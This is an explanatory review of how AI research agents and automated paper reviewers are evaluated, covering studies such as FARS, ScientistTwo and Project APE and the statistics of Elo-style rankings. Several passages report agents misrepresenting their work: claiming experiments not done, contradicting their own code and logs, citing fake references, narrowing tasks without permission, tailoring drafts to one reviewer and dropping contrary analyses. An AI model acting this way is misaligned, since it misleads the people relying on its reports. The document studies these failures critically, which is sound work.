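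Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the bias but say the papers were "unambiguously of poor quality". They have released the reviews and invited other experts to judge the papers, though for now those experts can examine only one. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the agent's version of the TabPFN paper and its detailed logs because the TabPFN team's own paper was not yet public in August 2026. Automated reviewers, which had no paper of their own, raised many of the same criticisms.

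Some core members of the study's team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, and they say this could have affected how they designed the test and read the logs. To make its expectations visible, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. The median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. Most respondents also expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. This did not happen, so the results did not simply match the team's expectations.

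Another objection is that the agents had six days, while the original authors had months. Kirgis and colleagues answer that they used only one question from each paper, that they set the budgets with the authors' advice, and that the agents left much of the money unspent. They also point out that the graders complained about the choice of experiments and data, and hardly at all about the amount of work. This is fairly convincing, but the design required a paper at the end, whereas a human researcher with nothing to show after six days would normally submit nothing.

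Two papers is also a very small sample. If agents could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions, they would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Human authors often fail too, since NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions and would reject both of two randomly chosen papers about 57% of the time. The low grades, a 1 and a 2, are more informative than the rejections because they are well below the borderline.

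The grades currently combine the effects of the agent's weaknesses, the short deadline and the graders' preferences, and nobody can separate them. A control group would help. The same graders could assess the agent's paper and one by human researchers who had the same question and the same six days, without knowing which was which.

### Similar tests by other teams

Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used a related method in the natural sciences. As Kirgis and colleagues describe it, AI systems produced full research papers, and experts compared each one with a human study of the same problem. The experts had not written the original study, so they had less reason to defend its approach. But the original studies were already public, so an agent could have found them online or learned about them in training.

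*Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* (Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what appears to be the same study. The study tested five systems, and none matched the scope or depth of the original research. Results varied from run to run, and the experts found serious fabrications and overconfident conclusions.

Gulluoglu and colleagues compared AI systems working alone with people who used AI as an assistant. One task was to predict which patients with inflammatory diseases would not respond to treatment. A system called Kosmos worked for about eight hours and wrote a polished report that claimed several major discoveries. The researchers inspected the work and found that Kosmos had missed two important data sets. It had also treated two others as independent when they were nearly identical, an error much like letting test images leak into a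 training set. A reader would need to know the data sets to notice this.

The researchers then gave Kosmos a data set they had prepared by hand. Its predictions for patients from studies it had not trained on scored 0.51, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The researchers' own predictions scored 0.61 to 0.63, which is better but still modest. On a different task, predicting chemical properties from small data sets, one AI system did as well as the human expert. These researchers were judging systems that competed with their own work, so the study has some of the same bias as a shadow evaluation.

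Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. In October 2026, Lee, Kim and colleagues published *Into the Unknown*, which used a similar design to test newer models. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, contributed unpublished ideas for extending their own papers and set the conditions that a successful follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 ideas, with no time limit.

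None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Most often the paper claimed work the agent had not done, contradicted its own code or reported numbers that did not match the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. Lee and colleagues also found that agents checked their own work too leniently, rarely abandoned a failing approach and reduced the scope of the task without permission, much as in the shadow evaluations.

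In this study, an agent running GPT-6 Astra graded the papers instead of the scientists, using lists of questions based on the scientists' conditions. It may have overlooked some of the mistakes it tends to make itself, which would favour the model that came first. The pass mark was also very strict, because a single failed question failed the whole check. If the judge had a 2% chance of wrongly failing an honest paper on each of 30 questions, the paper would pass only 55% of the time. The 84% failure rate is therefore not comparable with the 27.9% of FARS papers on which a reviewer recorded a violation. It also doesn't contradict the agents' honest record in the shadow evaluations, where Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deliberate misrepresentation.

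### Breadth and depth

The FARS study covers 140 papers, enough to estimate how often a problem occurs. But reviewers gave each paper only a little attention, and they wrote much more about what was wrong with a paper than about what caused it. For example, they noted badly designed experiments in 64 reviews but didn't explain why the system kept designing them.

The researchers in the shadow evaluations can offer an explanation because they followed two projects hour by hour. They saw an agent reject six ideas in 14 hours and then spend days defending a negative result, but they cannot tell how common this is. One way to find out would be to search the logs of all 166 FARS papers for the same pattern, which is possible because Analemma released its files.

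The two studies also tested different abilities. FARS chose its own questions, so a low score for contribution could mean that it picked an unimportant question or answered a good one badly. In the shadow evaluations, people had already chosen questions they considered worth months of work, so graders had only the answer to judge. This method needs graders who have already done the same research, so it cannot be extended to systems that choose their own questions, which may be ones nobody has worked on.

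## Automated reviewers and how far they can be trusted

Few machine-written papers can get as much expert attention as those in the FARS study and the shadow evaluations. An automated reviewer is a language model, or several combined, that reads a paper and returns scores, comments or a decision, usually in under an hour. Developers use these reviewers to compare versions of their research agents, improve drafts and support claims about how good the finished papers are.

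### How The AI Scientist's reviewer works

The automated reviewer that Yamada and colleagues built for The AI Scientist follows the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines. A language model reads the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and scores its soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, along with the model's own confidence. After producing five such reviews, the model acts as area chair and uses them to decide whether to accept the paper. This averages out random variation between reviews, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

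The researchers tested the program on 1,000 papers that people had submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2024, because ICLR's decisions are public. The program accepted 83% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and rejected 55% of those that ICLR had rejected. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 69%.

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. ICLR had rejected 65% of these papers, so a program that rejected everything would be right 65% of the time, as often as the automated reviewer, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

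Some of the ICLR decisions may have been in the model's training data. The researchers therefore repeated the test on papers from 2025, which came out after the training data ended, and balanced accuracy was 66%. The three-point difference from the first test is within the margin of error, so memorization probably did not help much.

### The comparison with human reviewers

Yamada and colleagues put the human figure at 66% and conclude that their program performs on par with people. The human figure comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and measures how well one committee's decisions match another's. The papers and the conference were different, and the errors went in opposite directions:

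| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good papers rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Bad papers accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |

The program is more lenient than ICLR's human committee. It accepted about 58% of the 2017–2024 papers, while the committee had accepted 35%. The program might suit someone who mainly wants to avoid missing good work, but someone who wants to keep bad work out would prefer the committee.

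The comparison also treats conference decisions as the correct answers. Because those decisions are noisy, even a perfect judge of quality would score well below 100%, so the program's 69% is better than it looks. In the earlier invented example of noisy reviewing, where about a quarter of submissions are strong, a judge who recognized every strong paper would have a balanced accuracy of about 81% against the conference's decisions.

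But a program could match a conference's decisions perfectly and still accept invented results, because human reviewers mostly take the experiments on trust. The test also used only papers written by people, and a program that has learned what accepted human papers look like may be easier to mislead with machine-written ones.

### When most of the papers are bad

As with blind review, a fairly accurate reviewer will accept mostly bad papers if good ones are rare. Suppose a research agent writes 1,000 papers, of which 100 are good, and the reviewer judges both kinds correctly 69% of the time. It accepts 69 of the good papers and 279 (31%) of the 900 bad ones, so only about 20% of the 348 accepted papers are good.

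The measured error rates give a slightly worse result, because the program makes more of its mistakes on bad papers:

| Error rates used | Good papers accepted (of 100) | Bad papers accepted (of 900) | Share of accepted papers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% correct on both kinds | 69 | 279 | 20% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 83 | 405 | 17% |
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48 | 153 | 24% |

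Human reviewers would do only a little better here, and would reject half of the good papers. But if half of the 1,000 papers were good, 69% of those the first reviewer accepted would be good.

A rejection is more informative. At the measured error rates, the program would reject 512 of the 1,000 papers, and only 17 of these, or 3%, would be good. A developer could discard half the papers for almost no money, but would lose one good paper in six, and people would still have to read the rest. These estimates hold only if the program has the same error rates on machine-written papers as on human-written ones.

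### Reviewing with and without the files

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a reviewer misses by reading only the manuscript. In a set-up called ResearchArena, three coding agents each wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science. The resulting 117 papers cost about $9 each to produce.

The researchers first submitted the papers to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free online tool that reads only the manuscript and uses ICLR's scale from 0 to 10. Next, the three coding agents reviewed all the papers, including their own, with access to the code and logs. They compared the reported numbers with the saved results and looked up the references. Finally, two of the researchers checked each paper and its files by hand, focusing on integrity because it is easier to verify than novelty.

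| Agent that wrote the papers | Average score from the manuscript | Average score with the files | Papers that contradict their own files | Papers with fake or incorrect references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Judged on the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers scored about as well as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, which the researchers estimated at 5.42 using the same tool. Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09 when the review also covered the files. Codex often wrote modest pilot studies, but its papers rarely contradicted their files. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

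The two rounds used different reviewers with different instructions, so some or all of the drop in scores may reflect harsher reviewing in the second round rather than what the files revealed. Kimi Code's score fell by about as much as Claude Code's, although Kimi Code's papers contradicted their files more than twice as often. A better test would have the same reviewers assess each paper once without the files and once with them. It would also include human papers with their code, to show how far those scores drop.

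The two rounds also differed on which subjects the agents handled best. The Stanford tool gave Codex and Kimi Code higher scores in fields such as computer vision, where experiments need graphics processors. The reviewers with access to the files scored all three agents higher in fields where an ordinary processor is enough, though for Codex the difference was tiny. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write more convincing papers in fields that need graphics processors, but that the experiments there are harder to run correctly.

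### How well the Stanford tool separates human papers

Zhang and colleagues also gave the Stanford tool 200 human-written papers from ICLR 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. The accepted papers scored 5.59 on average and the rejected ones 5.34. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random accepted paper would score higher than a random rejected one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

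The human reviewers' averages for the same papers were 6.54 and 5.02, a gap six times as large. But this comparison favors the human reviewers because ICLR used their scores to decide which papers to accept. A second group of human reviewers would also have shown a smaller gap.

The tool does not give a verdict, so the researchers read each review and decided whether it amounted to an acceptance. By this standard, the tool accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those that ICLR had rejected, a balanced accuracy of 62%. It accepted 41% of Claude Code's papers, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's. The written reviews therefore placed Claude Code's papers below the rejected human ones, whereas the scores had put them slightly above.

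### Human experts on the papers that passed

In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) asked people to check the papers that an automated process had accepted. The team turned eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, into research tasks and gave each task to six research systems. Of the 48 attempts, three produced no paper and eight produced papers that were too short. Three automated reviewers from a conference for AI scientists judged the other 37, and the process accepted ten.

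Three people with research experience in machine learning then reviewed each of these ten papers. Their average rating for each system fell between borderline reject and reject. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. One of the accepted papers received a strong reject from all three of its reviewers.

Gaddipati and colleagues told the human reviewers that the papers were machine-written so that they would not give the papers the benefit of the doubt, but this may have made the reviewers harsher. The study also cannot show whether the automated process rejected the right papers, because no human reviewed the other 27. If those were much worse, the process was still a useful filter, even though its standard for acceptance was too low.

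The overall ratings from people and programs correlated at only 0.29, but with at most ten papers, the true value could be from about −0.4 to 0.8. The correlations were higher for soundness (0.77) and contribution (0.84), so the programs' ratings may have partly reflected which accepted papers were better. Looking only at accepted papers also tends to weaken correlations.

The CycleResearcher system writes papers without running any experiments. The automated process accepted at least one of its papers, and people reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its work, the lowest rate for any system. This is weaker evidence against the reviewers than it seems, because two of the eight original papers were position papers, which argue for a view and may need no experiments. Still, unsound papers can win high automated scores, and these results suggest that people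 who read only the text can miss the same problems as an automated reviewer.

### Best in the ranking, low on the scale

Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, compared several models as judges. They took 15 research proposals by FARS and had four other systems each write a paper on every proposal. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these 60 papers and FARS's own 15 from 1 to 5.

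FARS came first with all three judges. Gemini and Claude gave its papers more than twice the average score of the next-best system, but the FARS averages were only about 2.1 to 2.5. The relative lead was so large because Gemini and Claude gave nearly all the other papers the lowest possible score.

The comparison favoured FARS in several ways. The proposals were FARS's own, the other systems used the much older GPT-4o, and for two of those systems a language model had merged three separate papers into one. A more even comparison might have shown a smaller lead.

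Human reviewers gave FARS papers an average of 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 10, well below the threshold of 6. FARS could still place first, because a ranking only compares the papers in a set, and the best of them can still be bad. Judging papers in pairs has the same limitation, since it also produces only a ranking. The combined model score of 2.27 and the human average agree surprisingly well, since both are about 32% of the way up their scales. This may be a coincidence, because the reviewers used different criteria and most of the papers were different.

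The Stanford tool gave 102 of the FARS papers an average score of 5.06, nearly two points above the human average on what is nominally the same scale. However, the tool rarely uses the ends of this scale, and the human reviewers had access to the files. Only one of the 102 papers scored 6 or more, but Zhang and colleagues counted 22% of the tool's reviews of FARS papers as acceptances. Whether a paper counts as accepted therefore depends heavily on whether acceptance is defined by a score or by someone's reading of the review. According to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), the public FARS collection includes the Stanford tool's reports, so other researchers can compare them with the human reviews paper by paper.

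### When the models agree

Ravideshik and Kejriwal treat agreement between the two judges, Gemini and Claude, as evidence that automated review is reliable. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 across all 75 papers. But both models gave a 1 to almost every paper from the four systems other than FARS, so the correlation would be high even if the scores did no more than rank FARS's papers above the rest.

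For the 15 FARS papers alone, the rank correlation between Gemini's and Claude's published scores is only about 0.2. Gemini gave one paper a 4 and another a 1, while Claude gave them a 2 and a 3. Fifteen papers are too few for a precise estimate, but the high overall correlation is no reason to trust either model's view of which FARS paper is best.

Across all the papers, GPT-5.4's scores correlated only weakly with Gemini's and Claude's, at about 0.32. It gave nearly every paper a 2, including most of those by FARS. A developer using only GPT-5.4 would have concluded that the five systems were about equally good, while one using Gemini or Claude would have found one system clearly better than the rest. The study had no human reviewers, so it cannot show which model was right.

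### What a 72.1% acceptance rate proves

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the strongest claims based on an automated reviewer. Its system, developed mainly at Google, takes a problem from a paper accepted at a leading conference, along with the paper's code, and tries to improve on the paper's results. It succeeded on 86 of 107 problems and wrote a paper on each of the 86. The Stanford tool accepted 62 of these papers (72.1%), so the system produced an accepted paper for 58% of the 107 problems.

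For comparison, the tool accepted 76.3% of the 38 human papers from NeurIPS 2025 that had supplied problems. The 72.1% is less impressive than this comparison suggests, because the tool also accepted 52% of the human papers that ICLR had rejected. The two research teams may have turned reviews into verdicts in different ways, but they probably used a similar threshold, since both found that the tool accepted 76% of the human papers that conferences had accepted.

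If so, this tool is only 76/52, or about 1.5, times as likely to accept a good paper as a bad one. Acceptance would raise a paper's chance of being good from 30% to 39%. The result is stronger evidence about the whole set than about any one paper. With 86 papers, the margin of error on 72.1% is between nine and ten points, so the rate is clearly above 52%. The Stanford tool's verdicts on ScientistTwo's papers are more like its verdicts on accepted human papers than on rejected ones.

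Whether they really are more like accepted papers depends on how the system produced them. Before finishing, ScientistTwo sends each draft to another automated reviewer, ScholarPeer, runs extra experiments to answer its criticisms and revises the text. It stops when ScholarPeer gives at least 8 out of 10, or after two rounds. Nam and colleagues kept the Stanford tool out of this process so that it could serve as an independent check. They report what happened to 49 of the papers:

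| | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by the Stanford tool |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| After one round | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| After two rounds | 93.9% | 69.4% |

The first round raised both reviewers' rates, so it must have improved something that both reward. That could well be quality, since the system had added experiments. The second round raised only ScholarPeer's rate. The drop in the other reviewer's rate amounts to just two papers and could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if the system had begun to tailor papers to one reviewer instead of improving them. This is a good reason to always test on a reviewer that the system has never used. Even then, two language models may both favor features that have little to do with quality.

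The Stanford tool also can't check whether the text matches the code. Nam and colleagues added a step to ScientistTwo in which one agent looks for such mismatches and another corrects the paper. Their automated audit found that 11 of 49 papers produced without this step described a method that differed from the code, while all 49 passed with it. The audit provides useful evidence of integrity that the acceptance rate does not.

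Nine experienced human reviewers provided further support, rating 33 of the papers 3.7 out of 5 overall. When they compared each paper with a human-written one, the overall result was a tie. They slightly preferred the human papers' methods and the machine's experiments. The developers ran this study, and the system started with problems that people had already chosen and worked on. Even so, the experts' ratings are better evidence of quality than the 72.1% figure.

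### Disagreement over accepted papers

Nam and colleagues also scored four papers accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for machine-written research where AI systems were both authors and reviewers. The papers averaged 3.8 with the Stanford tool and 3.0 with ScholarPeer, and neither tool accepted any of them, although the conference's automated reviewers had helped select them. Four papers are too few to judge the conference, but a developer who reports an acceptance should at least say which automated reviewer gave it.

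The tools can also be much harsher than people. The Stanford tool gave two papers by Zochi an average of 2.9 and accepted neither, although these presumably include the one that ACL accepted for its main conference. Three papers by The AI Scientist averaged 2.5, far below the tool's usual score for rejected human papers. Human reviewers had put one of the system's papers above the threshold for an ICLR workshop. The workshop's lower bar could explain that case, but with the ACL paper, either the human reviewers were too generous or the tool was wrong.

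### Trials at real conferences

Conferences have so far used automated reviews mainly to assist human review. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, each main-track paper that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and people made the decisions. The organizers reported that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and suggestions for the research.

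These opinions about the reviews don't show that the comments were correct. Respondents knew which reviews came from a machine, and authors may think more kindly of a reviewer that cannot reject their papers. The system did not choose any papers, so the pilot also could not show how well it would have done so.

ICLR 2025 tested a different use, in which a system of language models commented on the reviews instead of the papers. Thakkar and colleagues (2025) describe a randomized trial of more than 20,000 reviews. The system pointed out vague remarks, possible misunderstandings and unprofessional language, and reviewers could ignore its comments. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews, which grew by an average of 80 words. In a blind comparison, researchers found the revised reviews more informative.

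The random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, but it shows only that a model can help people write more useful reviews. Those reviews can still reach the wrong conclusion, even if they are longer and clearer.

### Where automated reviews help

Automated reviews are cheap and fast. In the shadow evaluations, two of the three outside reviewing tools were free, and the third cost $60 per review. Ravideshik and Kejriwal's whole evaluation took 15 to 30 minutes per paper. A developer can therefore review every paper a system writes, including the failures, which is usually too expensive with human experts.

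An automated reviewer can also apply the same instructions to every paper. This makes it useful for comparing versions of a system, because averaging over many papers removes much of the random error. Yamada and colleagues found that The AI Scientist's papers scored higher when it used newer language models or more computing power. But if the reviewer gives higher scores to the way newer models write, scores will rise even if the research does not improve. Having people assess a sample of papers from each version would help distinguish better research from a writing style the reviewer scores highly.

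The comments may be more useful than the scores. In the shadow evaluations, each agent could ask a helper for a review. The helper saw only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form, and in 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues compared the helper's final reviews with those by the human experts and found many of the same objections. In the TabPFN case, the helper wrote that failing with six signals does not show that every signal would fail, which was also Viet Nguyen's main criticism. In the Personas case, both the helper and David Africa objected that the agent had picked its personality traits by hand.

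The agents made poor use of this advice. The helper listed serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. A human expert would have made it clearer which problems required a new experiment and which needed only rewording. The agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford tool, the most lenient of the reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

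Kirgis and colleagues point out that the helper's record does not prove it can recognize quality. The human experts rejected both papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right. The overlap between the helper's objections and the experts' is some evidence that it was doing more than that, but a model can find faults in almost any paper. It would be easy to test this by giving the helper the human teams' own papers on the same questions, along with a few that NeurIPS had accepted, and checking whether it recommends accepting any of them.

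## Ranking papers by head-to-head comparison

A judge that gives almost every paper a 2 out of 5, as GPT-5.4 did with five research systems, might still be able to tell which of two papers is better. Head-to-head ranking uses this ability by asking a judge to pick the better paper in each of many pairs, then turning the answers into a ranking. The judge's verdict serves as the result of each comparison because research has no rules that determine a winner, as Go does.

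### From comparisons to ratings

The best-known way to calculate such a ranking comes from chess, where the physicist Arpad Elo developed it. Each player has a rating R, and the expected result of A against B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If there are no draws, this is A's expected win rate. If A leads B by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5. Since 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, A should win 1/1.316, or about 76%, of their matches.

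After each match, both ratings change:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

The actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. With K = 32, the favourite in this example gains 7.7 points if it wins and loses 24.3 if it loses. These changes cancel out if the favourite wins 76% of the time, so ratings tend to settle where the predictions are right on average.

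The formula also makes it unnecessary to compare every pair, which would take 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 papers. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, then A should beat C 91% of the time, even if no judge has compared A with C.

Like any ranking, Elo ratings have no built-in pass mark, since adding 500 points to every rating would not change any predictions. To get a reference point, the organizers have to include papers whose quality people have already judged in another way.

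### When preferences run in a circle

The formula assumes that quality lies on a single line, but a judge of research weighs several qualities at once. Suppose a judge compares three papers and always picks the one that is better on two of three criteria:

| | Soundness | Novelty | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Paper B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Paper C | Worst | Middle | Best |

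Head-to-head comparisons can fail to identify a best paper even when the judge applies a sensible rule correctly. Suppose the judge prefers whichever paper is better on at least two of three criteria, which are soundness, novelty and importance. If paper A beats B on soundness and importance, B beats C on soundness and novelty, and C beats A on novelty and importance, then each paper loses to one of the others.

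If the judge compares each pair equally often, the ratings that best fit these results are all equal, much as they would be if the judge tossed a coin. The formula then predicts that each paper has a 50% chance of beating each of the others, even though the judge's choice is certain every time.

An uneven schedule can produce a clear winner. If A meets B nine times and the other pairs meet once each, the best-fitting ratings put A about 206 points above C. That gap implies a 77% chance that A beats C, even though C won their only match.

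Finding such circles requires checking the individual verdicts. A judge who decided by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of all groups of three papers, and a perfectly consistent judge would produce none.

### Project APE

Most government policies never get a rigorous evaluation. Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) is an attempt to automate these evaluations. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich had launched it by February 2026, according to Big Muddy's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026).

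*Project APE*, a summary of the developers' account of their method, describes a system in which Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, chooses a question, downloads public data, writes and runs the analysis, and drafts the paper. If the data is unavailable, the system is meant to switch to another question instead of inventing numbers. Eleven models from seven companies rank ideas, review drafts, check code or judge the results. Papers that pass review enter a tournament against each other and against articles from two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

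The judge is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. The developers wanted a judge from a different company because models may prefer their own writing. They hide who wrote each paper, and they swap the order of the two papers so that neither benefits if the judge favours whichever comes first. According to Zampa's *Following the Crowd* (2026), the judge is instructed to reward questions that challenge conventional wisdom, credible methods even when a policy turns out to have no effect, and openness about limitations. It is also instructed to penalise weak methods, failed checks and shallow analysis.

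The project reports Elo ratings but orders the papers with Microsoft's TrueSkill system. TrueSkill keeps two numbers for each paper, an estimate of its quality (μ) and the uncertainty of that estimate (σ), which normally shrinks as the paper plays more matches. The ranking uses μ − 3σ, so a paper with an estimate of 30 and an uncertainty of 1 scores 27 and ranks above a newer paper with an estimate of 33 and an uncertainty of 3, which scores 24. This caution is sensible because a typical paper played only about once every ten days in April 2026, when the tournament ran about 50 matches a day for roughly 1,000 papers.

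### How the machine-written papers did

By 13 April 2026 the system had generated 1,000 papers. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, reports that human papers won 82.9% of their matches against machine-written ones, so the machine-written papers won at most 17.1%. Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a digest of a newsletter by the economist Scott Cunningham, gives earlier machine win rates of 4.7% to 7.6%, from a post of 2 March. Some or all of the rise could have come from a change of judge rather than better papers, because the judge in February was a different model, Gemini 3 Flash.

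The gap between human and machine-written papers seems larger in the ratings than in the match results. Zampa reports that human papers had an average Elo rating of 1743 in April, and machine-written ones 1263. Under the Elo formula, a paper with a 480-point lead should win 94% of its matches, while a win rate of 82.9% corresponds to a lead of only about 274 points. The ratings and the win rate can both be right, because the win rate can't be calculated from the two average ratings alone. If half of the matches had a lead of 200 points and half a lead of 760, the average lead would be 480 but the favourites would win only 87%. The tournament may also have matched human papers with the stronger machine-written ones more often.

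The human papers are also a high standard, because they had passed review at journals that reject most submissions. An AI-generated paper could lose to them and still be better than many papers that economists write. Zampa suggests adding unpublished and rejected human papers. Some of the human papers, or earlier drafts, may also be in the judge's training data, in which case hiding author names would not stop it from recognizing them.

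According to a catalogue entry on *Project APE*, its developers warn against using the papers for evidence-based policy making, and the judge may be biased. *HLER* (2026), which proposes a system with more human involvement, also identifies problems with invented hypotheses and too few checks on whether a study is feasible. A paper that fails APE's own tests for fabricated data or replication receives "virtual losses", which lower its rating as if it had lost matches. The ranking therefore reflects more than the judge's taste, but a reader cannot tell from a low rating whether the paper was dull or failed a check.

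### Ideas and execution

Li tried to find out why the machine-written papers lose. He compared 912 of them with 41 human papers and scored the idea behind each paper separately from its execution. For the ideas, a language model summarized each abstract and introduction in 120–150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, then estimated the probability that the idea was "exceptional". The estimates averaged 47.1% for the human papers and 16.5% for the machine-written ones. For execution, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored the full papers from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Human papers averaged 4.38 and machine-written ones 3.84.

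Measured in standard deviations, the gap was 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li concludes that ideas account for about 71% of the total gap (2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90)). This is a weak basis for such a precise figure because the size of each gap depends on how much the scores vary, and the two sets of scores come from different models using different scales. If one set contained more random error, its gap would look smaller even if the papers were the same.

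The idea scores may also be unreliable. One of the two models rated 30 of the 41 human papers as exceptional, a label meant for work at the level of the *American Economic Review* and four similar journals. Only nine had appeared in those five journals, and the other 32 came from a journal that the scale places one level lower. Li also notes that the models had learned mainly from decisions about management research.

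A paper's tournament rank correlated more strongly with its execution (rank correlation 0.398) than with its ideas (0.216). Li attributes this to the judge seeing whole papers, which show mostly execution. That is plausible, but the same model gave the execution scores and judged the tournament, so the higher correlation could partly come from using the same judge twice. For a single model, 0.398 is also rather low, since it means the model ordered the papers noticeably differently when scoring them one at a time than when comparing them in pairs.

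In 74% of the machine-written papers, the main method was difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an outcome between places that adopted a policy and places that did not. Only 24% of the human papers used it. Machine-written papers did about as well as human ones at robustness checks (3.91 against 3.98), but they were clearly worse at explaining why an effect occurs. Only seven of the 912 machine-written papers beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution.

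### Crowded and empty fields

Zampa asked whether machine-written papers do better on subjects that economists have already studied heavily. He collected about 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000 and used a language model to turn each into a list of numbers, so that abstracts on similar topics have similar numbers. For each paper in the tournament, he measured how close the 100 nearest abstracts were, because papers on heavily studied subjects have closer neighbours.

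Among the machine-written papers, a one-standard-deviation increase in crowding was associated with a rating 45 Elo points higher (95% confidence interval 7 to 83), after adjusting for the number of matches and the share of matches against other machine-written papers. The effect is modest, since 45 extra points would raise the expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 56%. Among the human papers, the estimate was 11 points, with an interval from −34 to 56.

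This could mean that agents write better papers where they have more examples to learn from, or that the judge, itself a language model, is biased towards familiar subjects. Zampa leans towards the first explanation, because that bias should have appeared in the human papers too. But there were only 41 human papers, and their confidence interval includes 45 points, the estimate for the machine-written ones. A direct test of whether the two groups differ was inconclusive for Elo ratings but found a difference in TrueSkill scores. Zampa calls the evidence suggestive, which seems right.

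### The false alarm about selective reporting

A judge that sees only finished papers may also miss how the authors chose their results. Economists often call an effect significant if its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above about 1.96. Trying several analyses and reporting the one that passes is known as p-hacking, and it leaves an excess of results just above this threshold.

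In March 2026 Cunningham collected all 651 papers that APE had produced by then and used an OpenAI model to extract and classify their contents (his description is in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*, 2026). He found a spike at t = 2 and concluded that the agents were p-hacking. He retracted the claim three days later, after a reader's question.

The spike came from rounding, because Cunningham had calculated the t-statistics from the rounded numbers printed in the papers. If a paper reports an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, dividing them gives exactly 2. But the unrounded estimate could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025 and the standard error from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true t-statistic could be anywhere from 1 to 5. Personal Learnings reports that when Cunningham left out the results that were exactly 2, his measure of the excess fell from 1.52 to 1.02, where 1 means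 no excess.

The corrected result removes the evidence of p-hacking, but it doesn't prove that the agents report everything they try. An agent can choose between analyses for reasons other than significance, and this need not leave a spike. In a separate experiment, Cunningham gave 300 Claude agents data on the minimum wage and nudged some of them towards a particular answer. Agents nudged towards job losses switched to methods that gave more negative estimates. Their logs showed that they dropped analyses that pointed the other way, which a referee reading only the paper would not have seen. Nobody had nudged APE's agents in this way, but the experiment shows why a tournament judge would need the logs as well as the papers.

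### Checking the ranking against something else

Neither Li nor Zampa had economists judge the same pairs as Gemini, and both acknowledge this as a limitation. It would be better to run such a test on pairs of machine-written papers, some far apart in the ranking and some close together. If most pairs matched a published article with a machine-written paper, the economists and the model could agree nearly every time just by preferring the published one, which would show little about whether they agree on machine-written papers. Two separate groups of economists should also judge some of the same pairs, because a model can't be expected to agree with economists more than they agree with each other.

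Independent agents could test the ranking by rewriting the analysis for 50 papers from the top and 50 from the bottom, using the original data. If they reproduced the results equally often in both groups, the ranking would be no guide to whether a paper's numbers are right, though it might still reflect how interesting the questions are.

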